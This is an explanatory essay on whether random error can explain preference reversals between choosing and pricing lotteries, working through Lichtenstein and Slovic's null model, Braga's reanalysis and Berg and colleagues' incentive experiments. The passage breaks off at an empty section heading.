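# Can random error explain preference reversals? Stochastic models of choosing, pricing and rating

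## What is a preference reversal, and what would it mean for it to be noise?

A preference reversal occurs when a person chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the option they rejected. Psychologists reported this pattern in decisions about simple lotteries in 1971, and economists took it up at the end of that decade. It troubles both groups because most theories of decision imply that someone who prefers an option will both choose it and value it more. It also matters in practice, because public bodies sometimes ask citizens how much they would pay for an environmental good and use the answers in cost–benefit analysis. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, warn that such prices could favour projects the same citizens would not choose.

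### Two lotteries and three tasks

One typical pair of lotteries that Loomes and Pogrebna used consists of a P-bet, which offers a high chance of a modest prize, and a $-bet, or long shot, which offers a low chance of a large prize. The P-bet gives a 0.8 chance of £12 and otherwise nothing, so it pays £9.60 on average. The $-bet gives a 0.25 chance of £50 and otherwise nothing, so it pays £12.50 on average.

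A participant prices the P-bet, prices the $-bet, and chooses between them. Each price should be the bet's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the participant finds exactly as good as the bet. Most experimenters ask for a selling price, which is the smallest sum the participant would accept to give up a ticket to play the bet.

A person's choice between the two bets should agree with the prices they put on them. Suppose someone prefers the P-bet. Each bet's certainty equivalent is, by definition, the sum of money exactly as good as that bet, so the P-bet's certainty equivalent must be better than the $-bet's. Since more money is better than less, it must also be larger. This holds whatever the person's attitude to risk, so two people can rank the bets differently and both be consistent. Someone who cares only about average winnings would price the P-bet at £9.60 and the $-bet at £12.50,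 and would choose the $-bet. Someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the money won, a common way to represent dislike of risk, would price them at £7.68 and about £3.13, and would choose the P-bet.

An experimenter also has to give people a reason to state their true price. In the procedure of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), the participant names a selling price for a lottery, and the experimenter then draws a counteroffer at random. If the counteroffer is at least as high as the stated price, the experimenter buys the lottery for the amount of the counteroffer. Otherwise, the participant plays the lottery. The stated price affects whether the lottery is sold but not how much the experimenter pays for it, so the participant does best by naming their true certainty equivalent.

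If we ignore ties between the two prices, every set of three answers falls into one of four cells. Braga estimates in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* that such ties usually make up less than 5% of cases.

| | Prices the P-bet higher | Prices the $-bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses the P-bet** | consistent | standard reversal |
| **Chooses the $-bet** | non-standard reversal | consistent |

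A participant who chooses the 0.8 chance of £12 (the P-bet) over the long shot, but asks £8 for the P-bet and £11 for the long shot, has made a standard reversal. If the same participant asks £13 for the long shot, the reversal is strong, because they have turned down a lottery they priced at £13 for one that can pay at most £12.

### The discovery

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, looked for preference reversals because their earlier work had suggested that choices depend mostly on a gamble's probabilities, while prices depend mostly on the amounts at stake. If so, people's choices and prices should contradict each other for a suitable pair of gambles. They built pairs with equal or nearly equal expected values, such as a 0.99 chance of winning $4 (otherwise losing $1) and a 0.33 chance of winning $16 (otherwise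 losing $2). In each of three experiments, participants first chose between the gambles in each pair, then priced the gambles one at a time. The percentages below show how they responded.

| Experiment | Chose P, priced P higher | Standard reversal | Non-standard reversal | Chose $, priced $ higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary stakes | 8.5 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 45.9 |
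| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary stakes | 26.1 | 27.1 | 12.7 | 34.1 |
| 14 students, selling prices, gambles played for money | 25.0 | 32.1 | 4.8 | 38.1 |

In the experiment with 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the P-bet. The imbalance shrank when people named the most they would pay for a gamble instead of the least they would sell it for. Selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above expected value, whereas buying prices averaged a few cents below it. The two buying prices in a pair were therefore closer together, and small fluctuations could flip their order either way. Eleven of the 14 students who played for money still made standard reversals, even though they had long individual instruction in the pricing procedure and answered every question three times.

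Lindman published similar results in the same year. Economists were slower to accept the finding. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, described their experiments as an attempt to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They expected stronger incentives and tighter controls to remove or greatly weaken the pattern, but it persisted.

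### Why the imbalance is the puzzle

People sometimes give different answers to the same question. In a 1951 experiment that Loomes and Pogrebna recount, Mosteller and Nogee offered people the same gambles on up to 14 occasions over several weeks. One participant always refused a gamble when its prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted it at 16 cents. Between those prizes, the acceptance rate rose from 7% to 93%, so the participant gave both answers at most of them. People who waver like this over a single question will also sometimes choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other.

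Random error alone, though, should produce both kinds of reversal. If a person truly prefers the P-bet, a slip in choosing produces a non-standard reversal and a slip in pricing produces a standard one. The opposite holds for a person who truly prefers the $-bet. If equal numbers of people hold each preference, and slips are equally common in both groups, the two kinds of reversal should be equally frequent. Among Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, however, the rate was 42.5% for standard reversals and 3.1% for non-standard ones.

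This is why, as Braga reports, most experimenters see the asymmetry, rather than the individual inconsistencies, as the challenge to preference theory. He also thinks they were too quick to conclude that the pattern could not be random, based on the lopsided counts and on gaps between the two prices that seemed too wide for chance. In his view, they were testing a model of random error without specifying it. The complaint is fair, because random error need not be symmetrical. The balance between the two reversals depends on how many people prefer each lottery and how often they make errors in each task, and error can raise a price for the long shot much further (up to £50) than a price for the P-bet (up to £12). Lichtenstein and Slovic did test and reject one explicit model, with separate error rates for choosing and pricing, but error could take many other forms.

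If reversals came from people who barely cared which gamble they got, those people should have reported weak preferences when they chose. In the largest experiment, students rated the strength of their preference after each choice, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the P-bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if they later priced the long shot higher and 3.06 if their prices agreed with the choice. Near-indifference therefore doesn't seem to be the source of the errors. Careless pricing still could be, because the students rated only their choices.

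### A stable value read with error, or an answer built by the task

Researchers who attribute preference reversals to noise assume that a person has a settled value for each lottery before being asked about it. Choosing and pricing are both imperfect ways of measuring that value, so they can give conflicting answers even when the value stays the same. Errors can come from inattention, misunderstanding the task or mishandling complicated information. The error-free part of such a model, which might be expected utility theory, is called its core theory, and the modeller adds a rule for how randomness enters. If this account is right, economists can keep the core theory and need only describe the errors better.

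The rival view is that people partly construct the answer when they are asked for it. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, bases this view on the failure of procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ordering of the options. If they do not, he asks, in what sense do preferences exist? Loomes and Pogrebna take no side on which kind of answer reveals a "true" preference. They use choices as the baseline for judging prices because most formal theories start from comparisons of two options, and they call this a convention.

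Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people construct a price for a gamble by starting from the amount to win, which is already in money, and adjusting it downwards for the chance of not winning, but not far enough. A P-bet needs only a small adjustment, so the error is small, while a long shot needs a large one and ends up overpriced. A direct choice offers no such starting point, and people can compare the two gambles feature by feature. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) made a related but more general claim that payoffs carry more weight in pricing than in choice.

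The 49 pairs in the experiment with buying prices give this mechanism some support. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the P-bet's, the more students priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55 across pairs), but prize size was unrelated to how many chose the P-bet (−0.03). The more the long shot could lose compared with the P-bet, the more students chose the P-bet (0.82), but this difference did not affect the prices. If choices and prices were noisy readings of one value, the same features of a gamble should affect both, and only the amount of scatter should differ. Some participants also noticed that they chose and priced differently. One told the experimenters that his way of choosing and his way of pricing were "two different models" and that he would not change either.

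Preference reversals can also be explained without error or construction. The argument that choices and prices must agree relies on transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Some theories drop this rule. Under regret theory, in which people weigh what they would have won by choosing otherwise, a person may prefer the $-bet to £8, £8 to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. Such a person would show a standard reversal while reporting their preferences with perfect accuracy. Researchers can test this explanation with choices alone, by looking for this cycle of preferences.

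### What happens when the question is repeated

A single set of three answers isn't enough to tell whether a reversal comes from random error or from preferences constructed differently in each task. Repeating the tasks can separate the two, because averaging the answers tends to cancel random error but leaves any difference between tasks.

Suppose a person's settled values are £8 for the P-bet and £6 for the $-bet, and each price they state misses the settled value by a normally distributed random amount, with a standard deviation of £1 for the P-bet and £3 for the $-bet. If they price each lottery once, the $-bet gets the higher price about 26% of the time. If the experimenter averages four prices for each lottery, the $-bet has the higher average about 10% of the time, and with sixteen prices less than 1%. Repetition helps with choices too, because a person who picks the wrong lottery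 one time in five will still pick the right one in most of a long series. With enough repeats, the majority choice and the average prices favour the same lottery, and reversals of both kinds disappear.

Now suppose the scatter is unchanged, but the act of pricing raises the centre of this person's answers for the long shot to £10, while their choices still favour the P-bet. A single pair of prices ranks the long shot higher about 74% of the time. Averaging four prices raises the figure to about 90%, and averaging sixteen raises it above 99%, so more data now makes the reversal firmer. Loomes and Pogrebna base their test on this contrast, though they use medians, which a few extreme prices barely affect. They argue that if reversals were only noise around one set of values, the pattern should largely vanish once medians of repeated answers replace single ones.

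This test can't rule out every noise explanation, because averaging removes only error that centres on the true value. If pricing errors for long shots tend to be too high, the average price will be too high however many prices go into it. A defender of the noise explanation could say that this is what happens, but would then have to explain why the errors are biased upwards. A bias that appears in pricing but not in choosing is very close to what opponents of the noise explanation mean by a constructed answer.

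Repeated answers also have to be fresh, and in the early work they were not. Lichtenstein and Slovic released the transcript of an interview with a student who had chosen three times between a 35/36 chance of 400 points and an 11/36 chance of 1,600 points, with small losses otherwise. He took the safer gamble every time. He priced it at 400 points each time, and he priced the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. His prices for the long shot varied a good deal, but all of them exceeded the most that the safer gamble could pay. The interviewer then led him through a series of trades based on his own answers, which left him with neither gamble and a loss of 149 points. He saw the point and admitted that he might change something, but he would not say that he would be happier playing the long shot, and he did not feel that a price below 400 would be honest.

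This reversal seems to have persisted when the questions were repeated, but the gambles match a pair from the experiment played for money, in which the experimenter reminded each participant of the first two answers before asking for the last. A student who hears his earlier price read out may simply repeat it. Loomes and Pogrebna instead mixed their repeats among many other questions, so that each answer would be as close as possible to a new judgement.

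## How many reversals of each kind should random error produce?

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested their explanation against a "null model" in which unreliable answers are the only cause of reversals. Everyone in the model has one true preference between the two bets, and both tasks sometimes misreport it. Three numbers describe a group of people:

- p is the share who truly prefer the P-bet.
- r is the choice error rate, the probability that a person chooses the bet they like less.
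- s is the pricing error rate, the probability that a person puts the higher price on the bet they like less.

A pricing error here means putting the two prices in the wrong order. If someone values the P-bet at £8 and the $-bet at £6 but asks for £11 and £2, both prices are wrong, yet there is no pricing error because the P-bet still has the higher price.

The model also assumes that the way of asking does not change anyone's preference, so the same p applies in both tasks. Errors in choosing are independent of errors in pricing, and each task's error rate is the same for people who prefer the P-bet and people who prefer the $-bet.

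### The four cells

A standard reversal can arise in two ways. A person who truly prefers the P-bet may choose it but misrank the prices, which has probability (1 − r)s. A person who truly prefers the $-bet may choose the P-bet by mistake but rank the prices correctly, which has probability r(1 − s). The table lists every combination of errors and the cell it leads to.

| Errors made | Probability | Cell, if the person prefers the P-bet | Cell, if the person prefers the $-bet |
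|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − r)(1 − s) | consistent, P-bet | consistent, $-bet |
| In pricing only | (1 − r)s | standard reversal | non-standard reversal |
| In choosing only | r(1 − s) | non-standard reversal | standard reversal |
| In both tasks | rs | consistent, $-bet | consistent, P-bet |

Each of the four cells appears once in each of the last two columns. The share of people in a cell is p times the probability beside it in the first of these columns, plus 1 − p times the probability beside it in the second.

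Each consistent cell includes some people who erred twice. They look consistent, but both of their answers favour the bet they like less.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 people truly prefer the P-bet, and that random error makes one choice in ten and four price rankings in ten wrong (p = 0.8, r = 0.1, s = 0.4). Of the 800, 720 choose the P-bet, and 288 of them make a standard reversal because they misrank the prices. The other 80 choose the $-bet by mistake, and 48 of them make a non-standard reversal because they rank the prices correctly. Of the 200 who prefer the $-bet, 20 choose the P-bet by mistake, and 12 of them make a standard reversal because they rank the prices correctly. The other 180 choose the $-bet, and 72 of them make a non-standard reversal because they misrank the prices. In total, random error alone leads 30% of people to make a standard reversal and 12% to make a non-standard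 one.

### What makes the two kinds unequal

Only a person who errs in exactly one task makes a reversal. Let x = (1 − r)s be the probability of erring only in pricing, and y = r(1 − s) the probability of erring only in choosing. Then:

- standard reversals = px + (1 − p)y
- non-standard reversals = py + (1 − p)x

Adding the two lines gives x + y, or r + s − 2rs. The total number of reversals therefore depends on the error rates alone, and p affects only how they divide between the two kinds. Subtracting the second line from the first gives (2p − 1)(x − y). Since x − y simplifies to s − r:

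standard − non-standard = (2p − 1)(s − r)

In the example, this gap is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, the difference between 30% and 12%. The gap disappears if the two preferences are equally common (p = 0.5) or if the two tasks are equally error-prone (r = s). Standard reversals are the more common kind only if most people prefer the P-bet and pricing is more error-prone than choosing, or if most prefer the $-bet and choosing is more error-prone than pricing.

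The gap also equals the share of people who choose the P-bet minus the share who price it higher, because people who do both are counted in each share and cancel out. In this model, random error produces an imbalance by shrinking the same majority by different amounts in the two tasks. In the example, 80% truly prefer the P-bet, but 74% choose it and 56% price it higher. Error moves both shares towards 50%, and it moves the pricing share further because people make more errors when pricing.

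The ratio of the two kinds of reversal also has a limit. If most people prefer the P-bet, the ratio of standard to opposite reversals is highest when nobody errs only in choosing (y = 0). The proportions are then px and (1 − p)x, a ratio of p to 1 − p. If most people prefer the $-bet, the ratio is highest when x = 0, where it is 1 − p to p. In both cases, the ratio cannot exceed that of people in the majority to people in the minority. If 80% of people prefer the same bet, the limit is 4 to 1, and the ratio in the example is 2.5 to 1.

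This limit is hard to meet in the 1971 results. The 173 students who named selling prices for imaginary gambles made 441 standard reversals and 32 non-standard ones, a ratio of almost 14 to 1. The model can reproduce that ratio only if at least 93% of true preferences favoured the same type of bet. The same calculation gives at least 68% for the students who named buying prices and at least 87% for those who played for money.

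### A test that needs no error rates

We don't observe p, r or s directly, but we can tell from the four cells whether any values of p, r and s could fit exactly. The test starts with two quantities that error shrinks by the same factor.

If r and s are the error rates in the two tasks, reversals make up r + s − 2rs of all answers. The share of consistent answers minus the share of reversals is therefore 1 − 2(r + s − 2rs), which factors into (1 − 2r)(1 − 2s). This difference is 1 when nobody errs and 0 when people guess at random in either task.

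The other is the product of the two consistent cells minus the product of the two reversal cells, which measures how closely choices and prices go together. If nobody erred, the consistent cells would be p and 1 − p, the reversal cells would be empty, and this quantity would be p(1 − p). Errors in choosing multiply it by (1 − 2r), and errors in pricing multiply it by (1 − 2s). Dividing it by the first quantity therefore removes the error rates:

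p(1 − p) = (product of consistent cells − product of reversal cells) ÷ (consistent share − reversal share)

All the cells must be entered as proportions. In the example, the consistent cells are 0.44 and 0.14, and the reversal cells are 0.30 and 0.12. The numerator is (0.44 × 0.14) − (0.30 × 0.12) = 0.0256, and the denominator is (0.44 + 0.14) − (0.30 + 0.12) = 0.16. Their ratio is 0.16, which matches 0.8 × 0.2.

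The product p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, its value when p is one half, so a result above 0.25 means that no combination of p, r and s reproduces the four cells exactly. If the result is below 0.25, the equation has two solutions, such as 0.8 and 0.2 in the example. The second can normally be set aside because it would require error rates of 0.9 and 0.6, meaning that people contradict their own preferences more often than they express them. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013), in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, give the matching formulas for the error rates. The choice error rate is the share choosing the P-bet minus p, divided by 1 − 2p. The pricing error rate has the same formula, with the share pricing the P-bet higher replacing the share choosing it. Both rates must also be between 0 and 1.

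When consistent answers outnumber reversals, the formula's result exceeds the limit of 0.25 exactly when choices favour one bet overall and prices favour the other. The P-bet's lead among choices (the share choosing it minus the share choosing the $-bet) is (2p − 1)(1 − 2r), and its lead among price rankings is (2p − 1)(1 − 2s). If both error rates are below one half, the two leads must have the same sign, so error can shrink a majority towards an even split but cannot turn it into a minority.

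This happened in all three of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments. Participants chose the P-bet in 51%, 53% and 57% of cases, but gave it the higher price in only 12%, 39% and 30%.

### The first rejection and Braga's objection

Lichtenstein and Slovic reported values of 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 for p(1 − p) in the three experiments. Their published cell shares give about 0.29, 0.27 and 0.30 instead, and their printed formula reverses the sign of the denominator. All of these values exceed 0.25, the largest value p(1 − p) can take for any real p, so the equation has no real solution in any of the three experiments.

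The model can still be true without an exact solution, because samples fluctuate and the observed cells may differ a little from its predictions. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore judged their values to be close to 0.25 and took p to be one half. The two kinds of reversal should then be equally common, whatever the error rates. They checked this with McNemar's test, which compares the numbers of the two kinds of disagreement. The test statistics were 338, 167 and 15.6, while chance alone would produce a value above 6.6 only once in a hundred times. They concluded that unreliability could not be the sole cause of the reversals.

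Braga objects that this rejects only the version of the model with p = 0.5. He also disputes that the values were close to 0.25, because small changes in p(1 − p) near its maximum correspond to large changes in p. If the three values had fallen below 0.25 by as much as they exceeded it, the solutions for p would have differed from 0.5 by 0.21, 0.26 and 0.14. The objection is good because an even split of preferences is the case in which the model cannot produce any imbalance.

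He therefore looked for the values of all three parameters that made the observed answers most probable. He capped the choice error rate at 0.5, reasoning that someone who never paid attention would pick either bet with equal probability and so be wrong half the time. The table shows his estimates. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the observed counts are from the fitted counts, and the last two columns compare the actual share of P-bet choices with the share the estimates imply.

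| Experiment | p | r | s | Chi-squared | P-bet chosen, actual | P-bet chosen, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary stakes | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 19.8 | 51% | 47% |
| Buying prices, imaginary stakes | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 5.4 | 53% | 48% |
| Selling prices, played for money | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 6.7 | 57% | 45% |

None of the estimates of p is one half, but Braga still rejects the model in every sample, at significance levels of 2% or better. The usual test has no degrees of freedom, because four cells that add up to 100% contain only three independent values and the model has three free parameters. Braga therefore supposes that one parameter had been fixed in advance, which would leave one degree of freedom. The fit could then be no better than the one in the table, so a model that fails with all three parameters free would also fail with one fixed. This method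 can reject the model but cannot confirm it, and for the same reason an exact fit in another dataset is weak evidence for the model.

Braga counts 444 sets of answers in the experiment with buying prices, but 66 students judging 49 pairs of bets gave about 3,200. With that number, the chi-squared statistic would be about 40 and the rejection much firmer. However, both his tests and the original ones treat every set of answers as independent, although each student supplied many. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is, especially in the experiment played for money, where 84 sets came from only 14 people.

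Berg and colleagues separately fitted the model to the 173 students' answers, obtained the same estimates (0.116, 0.456 and 0) and clearly rejected the model. Not every preference reversal experiment leads to rejection. Braga found a perfect fit for one set of auction prices, and Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010), in *Preference Reversals*, report that the model fits when the payment rules reward honest answers.

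### Why the best fit makes choices nearly random

The estimates for the 173 students look strange. They imply that 88% of true preferences favoured the long shot, that students never misranked their prices, and that their choices were wrong 46% of the time. The formula for the gap shows why the fit produces these estimates.

Standard reversals exceeded non-standard ones by 39 percentage points, so (2p − 1)(s − r) has to be about 0.39. If neither error rate can exceed one half, s − r is at most 0.5 in size, so 2p − 1 must be at least 0.79 in size. At least 89% of true preferences must then favour the same type of bet, and one task must be close to guesswork while the other is almost free of error. If the large majority favoured the P-bet, choices would have to be the accurate task, and about nine in ten would have gone to the P-bet, but only 51% did. If the large majority favoured the $-bet,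 prices would have to be accurate, and about nine in ten price rankings would have put the $-bet first, which is close to the observed 88%. The fit therefore treats the prices as almost free of error and the choices as close to guesswork.

When the estimated pricing error is zero, the other two numbers follow directly from the data. The estimate of p is the share of cases in which students priced the P-bet higher (11.6%), and r is the total share of reversals (45.6%). The model then comes within about two percentage points of every cell. It predicts 40.3% standard reversals against the actual 42.5%, and 5.3% non-standard reversals against 3.1%. These differences are small, but with more than a thousand sets of answers they are too large to be due to chance.

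The remaining misfit is in the link between choices and prices. Students split almost evenly between the bets, which the model can explain only if choices are close to coin flips, but coin flips would have no connection with prices. Students chose the P-bet in 73% of the cases where they priced it higher and in 48% of the cases where they priced the long shot higher. An error rate of 0.456 predicts 54% and 46%. A lower error rate would give the stronger link seen in the data, but it would also predict far fewer P-bet choices than the students made.

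The error rates cast more doubt on the model than its poor fit does. If an inattentive person is equally likely to pick either bet, half of these picks will match their preference by luck, so an error rate of 0.46 means that students ignored their preferences in about nine choices out of ten. Yet 65% of them never described a preference as "slight". In the experiment played for money, where Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed only each person's third and final choice, the error rate still implies that people ignored their preferences in about three choices out of four.

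The experiment with buying prices provides a sharper check because its bets varied more. With an error rate of 0.40, the share of students choosing the P-bet in any pair should lie between 40%, if none truly preferred it, and 60%, if all did. Students chose the P-bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time when the P-bet did. Both figures lie outside that range, so the choices responded too strongly to the possible losses to be as random as the fit requires.

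The two-error-rate model estimates no pricing errors because the prices were regular, whether or not they were accurate. In the first experiment, 70% of students never priced the P-bet above the long shot in any pair. The model can represent such a regular pattern only as a true preference for long shots. If students regularly overpriced long shots, it would still count their prices as correct and attribute the reversals to errors in their choices.

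The model's other assumptions could also be wrong. Braga points out that Lichtenstein and Slovic gave no reason why people with opposite preferences should misrank prices equally often, and errors in the prices might well affect the two groups differently. The assumption of a single p could also fail even if the task does not construct people's preferences, because it follows from expected utility theory but not, for example, from regret theory.

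### Why conditional rates can mislead

Many researchers have measured the imbalance differently, by comparing the fraction of people who reversed among those who chose the P-bet with the fraction among those who chose the $-bet. Braga reports that the first fraction is usually between 0.5 and 0.8 and the second below 0.2, but warns that unbiased randomness can produce this contrast too.

Suppose that only 10% of people truly prefer the P-bet and that both error rates are 0.2. Because the tasks are equally error-prone, the two kinds of reversal are equally common, at 16% each. But only 26% of people choose the P-bet, while 74% choose the $-bet. So 62% of those who choose the P-bet reverse (16 out of 26), compared with 22% of those who choose the $-bet (16 out of 74). This closely resembles the usual experimental result, even though both kinds of reversal are equally common. The rate is higher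 among those who chose the P-bet because most of them chose it by mistake and then usually priced the bets according to their true preference.

Braga's argument uses the simplest version of a model in which preferences vary at random. If everyone has the same probability h of pricing the P-bet higher, whichever bet they chose, then the fraction who reverse is 1 − h among those who chose the P-bet and h among those who chose the $-bet. With h at 0.2, the rates are 80% and 20%, however often people choose each bet. The two rates always add up to 1 in this version, but in most experiments they add up to between 0.7 and 0.9. So although the argument discredits the measure, it does not show that the simple version is correct.

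Conditional reversal rates can be misleading, as they are in an experiment that Berg and colleagues reanalyse. The payment rule gave participants a strong incentive to prefer the P-bet, and the two-error-rate model fits the results exactly, with p at 0.99. Standard reversals were more common than non-standard ones, roughly 29 to 16, even though participants reversed after only 11% of P-bet choices and after 80% of $-bet choices. The 80% rate produced fewer reversals because participants chose the $-bet only about 20 times out of 275.

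The reversal rates also change if the researcher groups responses by price instead of choice. Among the 173 students, the rate was 83% when they chose the P-bet and 6% when they chose the long shot. Grouped by price, the same responses give a rate of 27% when the P-bet had the higher price and 48% when the long shot did. Both pairs of rates count the same 473 reversals.

Braga recommends measuring each kind of reversal as a share of all answers. The expression (2p − 1)(s − r) gives the difference between the two shares. The choice of measure affects one of the best-known claims in the field, Grether and Plott's conclusion that real money made preference reversals stronger. They based this conclusion on a large rise in the fraction of P-bet choosers who reversed, but as a share of all answers, standard reversals became slightly less common when the stakes were real.

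## Do reversals look more like noise when honest answers are paid?

If people reverse because they answer hypothetical questions carelessly, paying them for honest answers should change how often they reverse. Grether and Plott tested this in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. Answers affected earnings for only one of their two groups. These are the counts, excluding ties.

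| | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Chose P, priced P higher | 49 (20%) | 26 (10%) |
| Standard reversal | 71 (29%) | 69 (26%) |
| Non-standard reversal | 14 (6%) | 22 (8%) |
| Chose $, priced $ higher | 111 (45%) | 145 (55%) |
| Total | 245 | 262 |

Reversals made up 34.7% of the answers in both groups, but payment may still have made a difference. If it stopped people from overpricing long shots but left their random errors alone, standard reversals would fall and non-standard ones could rise, so the total might hardly change. The total measures how often people's answers to the two tasks conflict, but we need all four cells to see whether the conflicts go mostly in one direction.

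The two-error-rate model fits the paid group but not the unpaid group. It reproduces the paid group's cells exactly, with 12% of people truly preferring the P-bet, a choice error rate of 0.32 and a pricing error rate of 0.08. For the unpaid group, p(1 − p) is 0.24, just within the limit of 0.25, but the solution requires an impossible pricing error rate of −0.85. The difficulty is the same as in the 1971 data. Unpaid participants priced the $-bet higher in 74% of cases but split their choices almost evenly, so the model needs choices that are close to coin flips. Such choices would contradict the prices about half the time, but only 35% of answers were reversals. The best fit within the allowed range has a chi-squared value of 5.8, and Braga's one-degree-of-freedom test rejects it at the 2% level.

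There is little evidence here that payment turned a bias into noise. The gap between the share choosing the P-bet and the share pricing it higher fell only from 23 to 18 percentage points, and samples of this size often differ by that much by chance. The bigger change was that paid participants favoured the $-bet more in both tasks. They chose the P-bet 36% of the time, compared with 49% in the unpaid group. The model fits the paid group because a clear majority of its choices favoured the $-bet, and random error can shrink a majority. Payment may not have caused that majority. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) gave four standard risk tasks to private investors, professional investors and students, and found no significant difference between paid and unpaid answers.

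### Pooling the experiments

In 2010, Berg and colleagues compared existing experiments that used truth-revealing incentives with those that did not. Such incentives are payment rules under which people do best by reporting their real preferences. The experiments were near-replications of Lichtenstein and Slovic's original study, and their reversal rates ranged from 22% to 54%. Incentives had only a marginally significant effect on those rates (p = 0.09). Pooled figures in the group's 2013 paper show that the pattern of answers changed more.

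| | No payment for outcomes | Truth-revealing payment |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of answers | 4,644 | 3,185 |
| Standard reversals | 31% | 24% |
| Non-standard reversals | 10% | 12% |
| Chose the P-bet | 52% | 41% |
| Priced the P-bet higher | 32% | 28% |
| Estimated p | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Choice error rate (r) | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Pricing error rate (s) | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Two-error-rate model | rejected | exact fit |

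Berg and colleagues call the model "noisy maximization" because people in it try to follow one stable set of preferences but make random mistakes. They report that it also fits most of the paid experiments individually. In their account, incentives bring choices and prices closer together but do not remove the noise, so reversals stay common.

The pooled figures are better evidence for this than Grether and Plott's alone, because standard reversals fell while non-standard ones rose slightly. But the paid and unpaid figures come from different experiments, which may have differed in more than payment. The estimates are also hard to believe. A choice error rate of 0.33 means that people ignored their preferences in two choices out of three, even though they were paid for the result. The same people supposedly ranked their prices wrongly only one time in eleven.

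### What an exact fit can show

Berg and colleagues say that the model fits the paid data as well as any model could. This is true, but the model has as many free parameters as there are independent proportions to match, and many other models can fit these four numbers equally well.

When consistent answers outnumber reversals, an exact fit requires the majorities in choosing and pricing to favour the same bet and be similar enough in size. The more popular bet has a lead over the other in each task, and the smaller lead divided by the larger must be at least the share of consistent answers minus the share of reversals. In Grether and Plott's paid group, the leads were 27 and 63 percentage points, a ratio of 0.43, which is above the minimum of 0.31. In the unpaid group, they were 2 and 49 points, a ratio of 0.04, which is below the same minimum. The minimum falls as reversals become more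 common, so noisier data are easier to fit.

An exact fit can also hide a bias. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people truly prefer the P-bet and that everyone chooses wrongly one time in ten. Suppose also that people tend to overprice long shots, so half of those who prefer the P-bet give the $-bet the higher price, while only a tenth of those who prefer the $-bet make the opposite mistake. On average, the four cells are then:

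- 98 people choose the P-bet and price it higher.
- 162 make a standard reversal.
- 82 make a non-standard reversal.
- 658 choose the $-bet and price it higher.

The two-error-rate model reproduces these counts exactly. It estimates that 11% of people prefer the P-bet, that 19% of choices are wrong and that 9% of price rankings are wrong, with no bias in the prices. Its estimate of how many people prefer the P-bet is little more than half the true figure, and its choice error rate is nearly double the true rate. A researcher with only the four cells could not tell that these estimates are wrong. Ruling out bias requires other evidence, such as knowing in advance which bet people ought to prefer.

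### Giving people a known preference

Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals and Induced Risk Preferences* (2003), used a method that supplies this knowledge. Their gambles awarded points instead of money, and the points determined the participant's chance of winning a prize on a spinning wheel. A participant who wants the prize should avoid risk if the first few points raise that chance more than later ones do, and seek risk if later points raise it more.

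In one pair, the P-bet gave a 35/36 chance of 9 points and otherwise 2, while the $-bet gave an 11/36 chance of 27 points and otherwise 1. A risk-neutral participant should value them almost equally, at 8.81 and 8.94 points. With the risk-averse wheel, the values are 8.71 and 4.09, and with the risk-seeking wheel they are 8.86 and 17.33. The experimenters therefore knew that p should be close to 1 with the risk-averse wheel and close to 0 with the risk-seeking wheel. In 2013, they added sessions in which the prizes were worthless and everyone received a flat fee. The two-error-rate model fits all six sets of data exactly.

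| Induced attitude to risk | Real prizes | Reversals | p | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | yes | 16% | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Averse | no | 40% | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Neutral | yes | 36% | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Neutral | no | 46% | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Seeking | yes | 37% | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Seeking | no | 40% | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

This is the best evidence for the noise account in their work. When the prizes were real, the model recovered almost exactly the preferences the wheels should have created. Participants with the risk-seeking wheel even showed the opposite of the usual imbalance, making 68 non-standard reversals and 24 standard ones. Random error should produce this pattern when nearly everyone prefers the $-bet and makes more mistakes in pricing than in choosing.

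It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary preference reversals. The wheels created large differences in value between the bets, so a moderate pricing bias would often be too small to change their order. In the usual experiment the bets are closer in value, so the same bias could reverse many rankings.

The experimenters could also compare each price with its correct value. With the risk-averse wheel, participants overpriced the gambles by an average of 4.1 points when the prizes were worthless, 3.5 with low stakes and 2.1 with high stakes. With the risk-seeking wheel, they underpriced them by 4.0, 2.0 and 2.0 points. Higher stakes reduced the average error, but the standard deviation fell from 7.8 to 6.0 points with the risk-averse wheel and rose from 8.7 to 9.6 with the risk-seeking one. So incentives seem to reduce bias more reliably than noise. Some of the remaining bias may come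 from the method. Prices were too high when participants should have avoided risk and too low when they should have sought it, as we would expect if the wheels only partly replaced their own attitudes to risk.

### Playing the gambles without paying for them

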